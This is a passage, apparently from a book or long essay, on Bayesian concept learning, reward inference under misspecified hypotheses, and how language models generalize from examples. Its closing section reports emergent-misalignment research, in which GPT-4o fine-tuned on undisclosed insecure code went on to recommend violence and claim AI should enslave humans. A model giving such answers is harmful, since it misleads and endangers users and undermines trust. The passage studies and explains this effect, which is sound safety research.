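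Alice was simulated too, so these tests don't show how well the method describes the mistakes of real designers. The method also depends on a correct record of what the designer had in mind. If Alice had considered lava and knew that this robot could cross it safely, the robot would take pointless detours. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases.

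*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward function for each training map. The robot combines these functions by multiplying their likelihoods, so the designer doesn't have to find one that works everywhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also extends the idea, by treating a designer who is short of time as uncertain about which written reward function expresses their preferences.

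All these methods can only choose among the reward functions that the robot can represent. If Alice's robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, and its reward functions could only be weighted sums of those amounts, probably none of them would match what she wanted.

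## When the learner lacks the right concept

If a Bayesian robot's list of possible reward functions doesn't include what the designer wanted, the robot will still settle on one of them. The posterior probabilities add up to one whatever the list contains, so they show which hypothesis is most probable among those listed, but not whether any of them is true.

### Growing surer of the wrong rule

Suppose a learner in the number game can consider only three rules, "multiples of ten", "even numbers" and "all numbers up to 100", and gives them equal priors. The true rule is "multiples of twenty", and the first four examples are 20, 60, 80 and 40.

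All three rules fit. The size principle favours "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 625 to 1 and over "all numbers" by 10,000 to 1, as it would for any four multiples of ten. The posterior of "multiples of ten" is 0.998, and four more examples raise its lead over "even numbers" to about 390,000 to 1. Yet half of the multiples of ten (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90) don't belong to the concept, and the learner is almost certain that they do.

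No positive example will contradict this rule. The likelihood doesn't reveal the problem either, because under "multiples of ten" every sequence of four multiples of ten has the same probability, 1 in 10,000. The only clue is that all four examples are also multiples of twenty, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Bayes' rule can use this coincidence only if one of the learner's hypotheses explains it. If "multiples of twenty" were among them, its likelihood would already be 16 times as high as that of "multiples of ten".

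A learner with a grammar could invent the missing rule by joining "multiples of ten" and "multiples of four" with "and". But a learner that checks many patterns is likely to find one by chance. If it checks 16 unrelated patterns that each have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing, at least one will appear 64% of the time. A low prior for invented rules guards against this. If the new rule starts out 32 times less probable than "multiples of ten", it becomes equally probable after five examples and more probable after six. Fodor's objection still applies, because the learner can only invent concepts that it can build from parts it already has.

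A learner that considers a very broad rule may not detect that it lacks the right concept, even when the examples contradict all its narrower rules. If the true rule were "odd numbers", the first example would leave only "all numbers", and the learner would then be certain that 8 belonged to the concept, however many odd numbers it saw.

### The unlocked building

An observer can also misjudge what someone wants when that person lacks a concept. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a woman who wants coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

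Their solution is to infer her reward function, R, together with her construal, M, which is the simplified picture of the situation that she plans with.

P(R, M | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, M) P(R, M)

For example, suppose an observer sees her on three mornings in different parts of the city. On the first, an open street leads to a bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she chooses her favourite 95% of the time when both seem reachable, and always goes to the restaurant when the bakery seems out of reach.

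| She prefers | She knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

If all four combinations were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she prefers the bakery is now 0.91. An observer who assumes she knows about the buildings compares only the first and third rows and gives the bakery a probability of 0.05.

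Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on what this mistake can cost, which they take from earlier work by Viano and colleagues:

loss ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

The loss is the difference in long-run reward between the behaviour learned by an observer who models the construal and the behaviour learned by one who doesn't. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. D measures how far the person's idea of where a move leads can differ from the truth, and ranges from 0 to 2.

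The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, which Rane and colleagues take as a sign of serious risk. But a high limit doesn't mean that the loss is high, because the limit can exceed the largest possible loss. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so the rewards of two plans can differ by at most 20. If the person wrongly believes that a single door is locked, D equals 2 and the limit is 180, nine times the largest possible difference.

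The simulations are better evidence. Rane and colleagues used three mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some of which had light blue notches that people could walk through. Each simulated walker preferred one goal, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hard case, the walker preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, so it reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The model that inferred only rewards gave a high probability to this walker preferring yellow. The joint model correctly inferred pink, and did about as well as the simpler model when walkers understood the notches.

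A hundred people then watched replays of the same routes and judged what each walker preferred and whether it had realized it could use the notches. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. People's average judgments of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the reward-only model, but each correlation was calculated from only four cases.

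Most people can therefore make this inference, though it is clearly harder than the others. The instructions made it easier by explaining that some people might overlook the notches and that a goal might then seem inaccessible, so participants didn't have to think of this possibility themselves. It was also built into the joint model. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features that a person might overlook.

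### Options the person never had

The woman at the fast-food restaurant knew of fewer options than the observer assumed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of error more generally in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her choice is not evidence of any of these preferences, because she noticed only one pack.

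The error can even make a robot believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman dislikes lava but has only two routes, which cross 5 and 6 squares of it, and she takes the one with 5. A robot with a rationality parameter of 1 considers two equally probable hypotheses, that she loses a point for each square or that she gains one. If the robot knows her options, it assigns a probability of 0.73 to her disliking lava. If it wrongly thinks her options were 1, 3 and 5 squares, she seems to have picked the worst route for someone who dislikes lava, and the probability falls to 0.02.

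Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds. They measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options:

- When the robot's list included the person's best option, and each list also had options that the other lacked, the average loss was about zero.
- When the robot's list included all the person's options and a better one that the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23.
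- When the robot's list included a better option that the person didn't have, but also left out some that the person did have, the average loss was 2.06.

At least half of the cases in each group involved no loss, and the high average in the last group came from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each error is as likely as its reverse. In that case, the errors that hurt the robot are balanced by errors that help it.

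They suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. In the lava example, adding the 6-square route to the robot's list raises the probability of "she dislikes lava" from 0.02 to 0.06, but the robot is still badly wrong because it still thinks she could have crossed only one square. The experiments mostly used random lists of options, so they don't show how often real people's blind spots would lead to the worst kind of error.

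### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot might at least detect that its hypotheses are inadequate. Most models fix β, the rationality parameter from inverse planning, in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead infers β along with the person's objective. A low β for every objective suggests that none of them explains what the person did.

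Suppose there are ten ways to move a cup, and the robot knows of two objectives: staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. If β is high, a person chooses the best path for their objective 90% of the time, and the other nine paths share the remaining 10%. If β is zero, each path has a probability of 10%. A path that is best for neither objective is therefore nine times as likely if β is zero as if it is high, under either objective. Two such paths are 81 times as likely. The robot can then stop and ask for help, or keep its earlier beliefs, instead of choosing the objective that fits slightly less badly.

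Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When people tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's objectives, the method assigned high confidence to the right objective in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's objectives, the method assigned low confidence to every objective.

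The method failed when the people guiding the arm started in a different position. Some people then moved the arm along paths that avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The same problem arises in the number example, where "multiples of ten" fits 20, 60, 80 and 40. Other people moved the arm straight past the laptop, and including their paths lowered the robot's confidence. Varied examples therefore help, but a robot with a richer set of objectives needs more examples, because a wrong objective is more likely to fit.

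Confidence can also be low because the robot's model of how people act is wrong. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but by the robot's formula they should have lowered it at once. The robot couldn't clearly identify the right objective from a single demonstration, although it could from all 12 together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong model of how people act from a missing objective.

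In a second study, 12 new participants corrected the robot by pushing its arm while it moved. When they corrected something the robot had no concept of, such as the angle of the cup, a robot with a fixed β wrongly changed its beliefs about the table. The robot that estimated β made significantly fewer of these errors and ended up closer to the intended behaviour, although it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright. When the robot had the relevant concept, the two methods performed about equally well.

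### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker and colleagues' robot finds more specific gaps and asks about neglected features, such as the distance to the laptop. It judges whether a feature varies suspiciously much by comparing the demonstrations with simulations in which the demonstrator cares about that feature and simulations in which they don't.

In their study with 12 people, participants knew from the start that the robot should stay away from the laptop and from people. They gave new demonstrations after a plain request, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the robot's behaviour fell by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot, but rose by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. More demonstrations therefore made the behaviour slightly worse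 unless people knew what to concentrate on. But the gain was measured under ideal conditions, because the robot always named the right feature and the algorithm gave that feature extra weight only in that condition.

Giving another demonstration may be hard for someone who struggled with the first. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead have the robot show two movements and ask which one the person prefers. Before asking, the robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it has learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then chooses questions by expected information gain, so most of them concern the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features to attend to.

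In simulations with few questions, this approach did up to 30.8% better than the usual method, which starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations. In a study with real users, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the result, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

Both methods assume that the feature is already on the robot's list. If the list didn't include distance to the laptop, the robot couldn't notice that this distance varied or ask about it. These methods therefore help when a person has neglected a concept that the robot has, whereas Bobu and colleagues' method can sometimes reveal that the robot lacks one. A robot could combine the two approaches, asking an open question when nothing on its list fits and a specific one when it knows which feature is unclear. It would still need a way to turn the answer to an open question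 into a new feature.

### Learning from more human-like similarities

Another approach is to start the learner with a representation closer to people's own. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. A young child who lacks the concept of volume thinks that a tall glass contains more juice than a wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may then disagree about whether the juice is divided fairly, although both want to be fair.

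Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether more human-like representations help a machine learn moral judgments. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then chose among 25 of the actions 1,000 times, and each time its reward was the chosen action's moral rating with some noise added. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

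The program predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, so its success depended on what it treated as similar. Wynn and colleagues took similarity scores from 20 language models and measured how well each set matched people's. Programs with more human-like scores chose more moral actions among the 25 new ones, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.77 when they compared only the similarities between old and new actions, which makes sense because the program generalizes from old actions to new ones.

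Other differences between the models could have explained the correlation. But when Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed people's similarity ratings into each model's scores, every model's performance improved.

A control experiment gave the program an unsuitable representation, in which actions counted as similar if their descriptions were similar in length. The program then chose an immoral new action 438 times in 1,000, compared with about 18 times when it used people's similarity ratings. By length, stealing a quarter is closer to paying for a cup of coffee than to refusing to pay the taxi driver, so a penalty for the theft discouraged the program from paying for coffee more than from refusing to pay the driver.

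Human-like similarity also helped with eight of nine other qualities that people had rated, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The exception was an action's difficulty, perhaps because that depends on who is doing it. While the programs were still learning about morality, those with more human-like scores took slightly more immoral actions, but these were mostly mild.

This approach makes many concepts easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular one is available. The ratings were averaged across English-speaking Americans, so a representation that matches them may still lack a distinction that matters to a particular user.

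## Whether language models generalize from examples as people do

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up people's habits of generalizing as well as their concepts. The number game is a convenient test because Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset already records people's answers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, put the same questions to o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. For each set of examples, they asked it a yes-or-no question about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged the answers over ten repetitions.

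They compared o1-mini's answers with people's and with those of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's. They measured the distance between answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The Bayesian model's answers were 0.36 from people's on average and 0.56 from o1-mini's. People's answers were also closer to the Bayesian model's than to o1-mini's.

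The difference was greatest with a single example. Given only 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted 15 and little else. With more examples, o1-mini's answers came closer to the Bayesian model's, and with four they were about as close as people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to find out which version best matched each set of answers.

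| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Standard, with fitted parameters | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable rule only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rule with the highest likelihood only | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Choosing the rule with the highest likelihood is the same as Bruner's strategy of picking the smallest rule that fits. The hypothesis space includes intervals that contain a single number, so after the example 15 this strategy picks "15 and nothing else", which has a likelihood of 1, compared with 1/20 for "multiples of five". This reproduces o1-mini's behaviour with one example, but so would a model that didn't guess from so little evidence. The match therefore doesn't establish how o1-mini reached its answers.

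With fixed settings, the model without the size principle fitted people's answers slightly better than the model with it (0.33 against 0.36). When Bazigaran and Sohn adjusted the balance between mathematical rules and intervals, and the allowance for stray answers, the model with the size principle fitted better still, at 0.30, but they did not fit a version without it in the same way. The averages also include sets with only one example, where the size principle has least effect. People may well use the principle less fully than the standard model does, as they did in Navarro and colleagues' experiments, but this comparison doesn't show that they ignore it.

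The evidence that o1-mini relies more on mathematical rules than people do is also modest. The best-fitting prior gave such rules a share of 1 for o1-mini and 0.9 for people. Other models from 2024 gave less orderly answers. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to generalize beyond the examples, and Llama 3 8B, at its most predictable setting, often accepted nearly every number. These results don't show how current models would perform.

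### Putting the candidate rules in the question

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested the size principle more directly, using five models from 2023 and 2024. They first confirmed that people's answers in the same dataset matched the smallest fitting rule more often as the number of examples increased, which is good evidence that people use something like the size principle in this task.

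They used a list of 500 prominent cities as well as numbers. If a program has produced Frankfurt and Marseille, it might be listing cities in Europe (116 of the 500) or in the northern hemisphere (449). Under strong sampling, the two examples favour Europe over the northern hemisphere by (449/116)², or about 15 to 1, so a learner that uses the size principle should reject Tokyo.

When the researchers simply asked the question, the models mostly showed no such preference and tended to answer yes to almost everything. Llama 3 8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, whereas people accepted 24%. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, improved only marginally with three or four examples. GPT-4o was nearly always right about whether a given number had a given property, so ignorance of arithmetic can't explain this.

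The researchers then listed each number's properties before asking the question (64, for instance, is even, a perfect square and a power of 2). With these lists, GPT-4o's answers narrowed with more examples, much as people's did. Adding two worked examples, whose answers were explained by naming a shared property, had a similar effect. The smaller models improved less consistently.

The list of properties in effect supplied the hypothesis space, as Tenenbaum's handwritten list did for his model. GPT-4o could apparently favour the narrowest rule once the candidates were listed, but didn't use them when it had to answer at once. Having a model list several candidate rules first might therefore help it work out the intended one, as the models built by Ellis and by Piriyakulkij and colleagues do.

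Language models do better as models of people when the rules are logical. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compares several language models with Bayesian models on an existing experiment about logical concepts. The language models fitted people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they are probably not just implementing the Bayesian models' calculation.

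A related question is whether similarity alone could produce human-like generalization. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, used eight trained image-processing networks to measure the similarity of Lewis and Frank's pictures. People were less likely to extend a word to pictures that were less similar to the examples. But after three dalmatians or their equivalents, they extended it to only 1% of the most distant relatives, such as other animals, and after three varied examples they extended it to 78%. No single cut-off for similarity reproduced that jump of 76 percentage points. The best cut-off produced a jump of 67 points, a shortfall of only about one picture in 12, so this is mild evidence that people also take account of how varied the examples are.

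### Training a network on a Bayesian learner and then on people

Researchers can also train a network to generalize in a particular way. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang did this for the number game in two stages. They first drew rules at random from the prior of Tenenbaum's model, drew examples from each rule, and trained a network to predict which other numbers belonged. After 100,000 such exercises, the network's predictions for unfamiliar sets correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997, even though the researchers never had to calculate a posterior for it to copy.

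In the second stage, they trained the network further on people's answers to 178 of the sets in Bigelow and Piantadosi's dataset. They used 26 other sets to decide when to stop training and kept 51 for the final test. On those 51, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. A network trained only in the first stage reached 0.65, and one trained only in the second reached 0.54.

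A correlation of 0.66 means the Bayesian model accounts for about 44% of the variation in people's answers, far less than the 91% for Tenenbaum's eight participants. Many sets in the larger collection are more ambiguous than his, and part of the unexplained variation is noise, because each average comes from only about 12 people.

Some of the Bayesian model's errors are systematic. Given the examples 66 and 78, it assigned "multiples of six" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. There are 16 multiples of six up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours the narrower rule by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. People largely overlooked multiples of six or found them less compelling. When Lake and colleagues described the fully trained network's answers as a mixture of simple rules, "even numbers" had a weight of 0.46. "Numbers ending in 6" also had some weight, although 78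 breaks that rule. Given 8, 80 and 48, people accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which even the trained network didn't predict.

Changing the prior does little to fix these errors. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for every one of the 5,084 hypotheses, the correlation rose only to 0.67. It reached 0.78 when they also let each hypothesis produce numbers with any probabilities, which took more than half a million parameters. Most of the improvement therefore came from dropping the assumption that examples are uniform draws from an exact rule. The size principle depends on this assumption, so the result supports the same conclusion as Bazigaran and Sohn's, with better evidence.

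Lake and colleagues used the same method in three other domains. The table shows how much lower each alternative's natural log-likelihood was than the two-stage network's on answers not used in training.

| Domain | Bayesian model | First stage only | Second stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 3,175 | 3,278 | 3,307 |
| "Wudsy" rules | 9,600 | 7,826 | 37,503 |
| Shepard's categories | 294 | 340 | 664 |
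| Made-up instructions | | 123 | 1,310 |

In the "wudsy" experiment, the network captured people's preference for simple rules. When the rule was "the largest blue object", for example, people and the network both leaned towards accepting other blue objects. The test used new sequences of examples, but mostly for rules that the network had been trained on. The network also improved on the 11 rules that were new to it, so it had not just memorized which rules people find hard.

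For Shepard's categories, the network learned to predict how adults aged 18 to 21 and adults aged 60 to 87 improved with practice. It closely followed the shape of their learning curves but was more accurate than the people were, at 87% compared with 79% for the younger group and 78% compared with 66% for the older group. A network trained on one laboratory's participants predicted another laboratory's participants nearly as well as one trained on the second laboratory's own data.

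In the fourth task, people learned made-up words for colours and for ways of arranging them. If "dax" means red and "zup" means yellow, "dax blicket zup" might mean red, yellow, red. People gave the intended answer to new instructions 81% of the time. In about a quarter of their errors, they replaced each word with one colour. After training on answers from 166 other people, the network made the same mistake in 44% of its errors.

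The two-stage network predicts people's answers better than the Bayesian models do, but the improvement comes from training on human answers, and the network doesn't explain why people answer as they do. Lake and colleagues also say the two stages aren't an account of how children develop. The network is mainly useful for showing where a Bayesian model's predictions are wrong.

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths described a precedent for the first stage in 2023. It was a way to transfer, or distil, the prior of a Bayesian model into a neural network, which could then learn language from fewer examples. Distilling a prior seems to matter, because the networks in the table that were trained only on people's answers did worst in every domain.

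### Learning a user's preferences from a few choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to a practical problem. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user may have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none, so there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users with at least one preference.

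An exact Bayesian assistant that began with all 624 hypotheses equally probable was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. Most language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, stayed at 37%, where random guessing would score 33%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three open models of about that size on five-round conversations. In one version of the conversations the assistant always gave the correct answer, and in the other it gave the Bayesian assistant's best guess, which was often wrong. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three models after five rounds. The training conversations covered only flights, not hotels or shopping.

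| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Online shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even though some were wrong, than from correct answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the guesses teach a model to stay uncertain. Noise in the correct answers may also play a part. Suppose that, of the users who fit the evidence so far, 60% would choose flight A and 40% flight B. The Bayesian assistant recommends A every time, but the correct answer is B in 40% of such cases. In ten such conversations, there is only a 63% chance that A is correct in more than half. A model trained on correct answers therefore has to learn from details that nobody could have inferred from the conversation.

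Qiu and colleagues also had 500 real people choose flights. Models trained on Bayesian guesses again did better than those trained on correct answers. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that language models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a good first guess for real travellers. The trained models even did better than the exact Bayesian assistant. People's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated, so the assistant's model of the user was misspecified, and the language models handled the inconsistencies better.

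A model could make good recommendations without keeping track of probabilities internally. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such tracking in the trained versions of Gemma, and could decode estimates of the user's preferences from activity in the models' middle layers. They then altered that activity to represent a different user and checked whether the recommendations changed exactly when they should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 on this test, where 0.5 is chance, and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

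Tsvilodub and colleagues also entered the decoded preferences into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This barely improved on the first model's own recommendations, but it improved on those of the model trained on correct answers by nine percentage points, so that model contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

However, the flight task doesn't test the size principle. The flights offered don't depend on what the user wants, so each choice only counts against the preferences that conflict with it. A model could learn to make these inferences perfectly and still accept 88 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether their method would help newer models that reason in words before they answer.

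### Broad lessons from narrow training

Language models sometimes generalize much too widely from their training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, some answers recommended violence or asserted that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions.

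The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It was nearly absent in weaker models, but its rate was about 50% in GPT-4.1. The rate also depends on the questions, and GPT-4o's was only 6% on a broader list of 48. Training on insecure code was not enough to cause it, since the model did not become broadly misaligned in the same way when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

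The result looks like the reverse of the size principle, though this is an interpretation, not a finding of Betley and colleagues. "Writes bad code" is the narrow rule and "behaves badly" is the broad one. Suppose code accounts for a tenth of the situations in which a badly behaved assistant could do harm. If the training examples were random draws from those situations, each would favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1, and 6,000 of them would reduce the probability of the broad rule to practically zero.

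But this kind of training usually adjusts a model to predict the answers given the requests, and doesn't reward it for explaining why all the requests were about code. Both rules predict insecure code in every case, so their likelihoods are equal, as under weak sampling, and their relative probability depends only on the prior. Suppose a learner starts out 99% sure that the assistant behaves well and divides the remaining 1% equally between the two bad rules. The insecure code rules out good behaviour, so each bad rule rises to 50% and stays there however many more examples follow. If the user asks for insecure code, a well-behaved assistant might write it too, so good behaviour remains the most probable explanation.

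Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes a similar explanation, in which bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who wrote them. A model's representation of the author influences its answers on every topic, so the effects of changing it spread across topics. Alternatively, the spread may be a by-product of training, if the adjustments that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour.

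To compare these explanations, Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training and found a pattern of activity that distinguished reckless from careful speakers across four unrelated topics. Blocking this pattern during harmful training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. These results support the idea that the model already had a general notion of a reckless speaker. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the narrow lesson from the general one.

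Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data did more general harm when it covered four topics instead of one. A learner that prefers short rules should behave this way, because the narrow rule would have to list all four topics. Xu and Tenenbaum's participants similarly extended a word more widely after seeing three different animals than after seeing three dalmatians. But Betley and colleagues' control did not reduce harmful answers in this smaller model, which gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code for educational use.

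Similarity to the training data also affects how models generalize. Betley and colleagues' models gave more harmful answers when a question asked for a reply in the format of the training data, such as Python code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would produce harmful answers from the model's activity on those questions before the training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the effect as ordinary generalization from data rather than attribute a malicious personality to the model. A Bayesian learner would also behave worse on questions closer to its training data if it averaged over rules of intermediate breadth, such as "behaves badly in anything that resembles programming", so these results don't decide between the explanations.

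The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With answers of equal length, further training could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the reason for such broad generalization as an open question.

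If the prior determines how broadly a model generalizes from insecure code, training it on more insecure code won't make it generalize more narrowly. Adding examples of good answers on other topics should, because the broad rule predicts bad answers there. These examples would help distinguish the broad rule from the narrow one, just as asking the friend whether the hidden die has an 8 helps distinguish between the possible dice.
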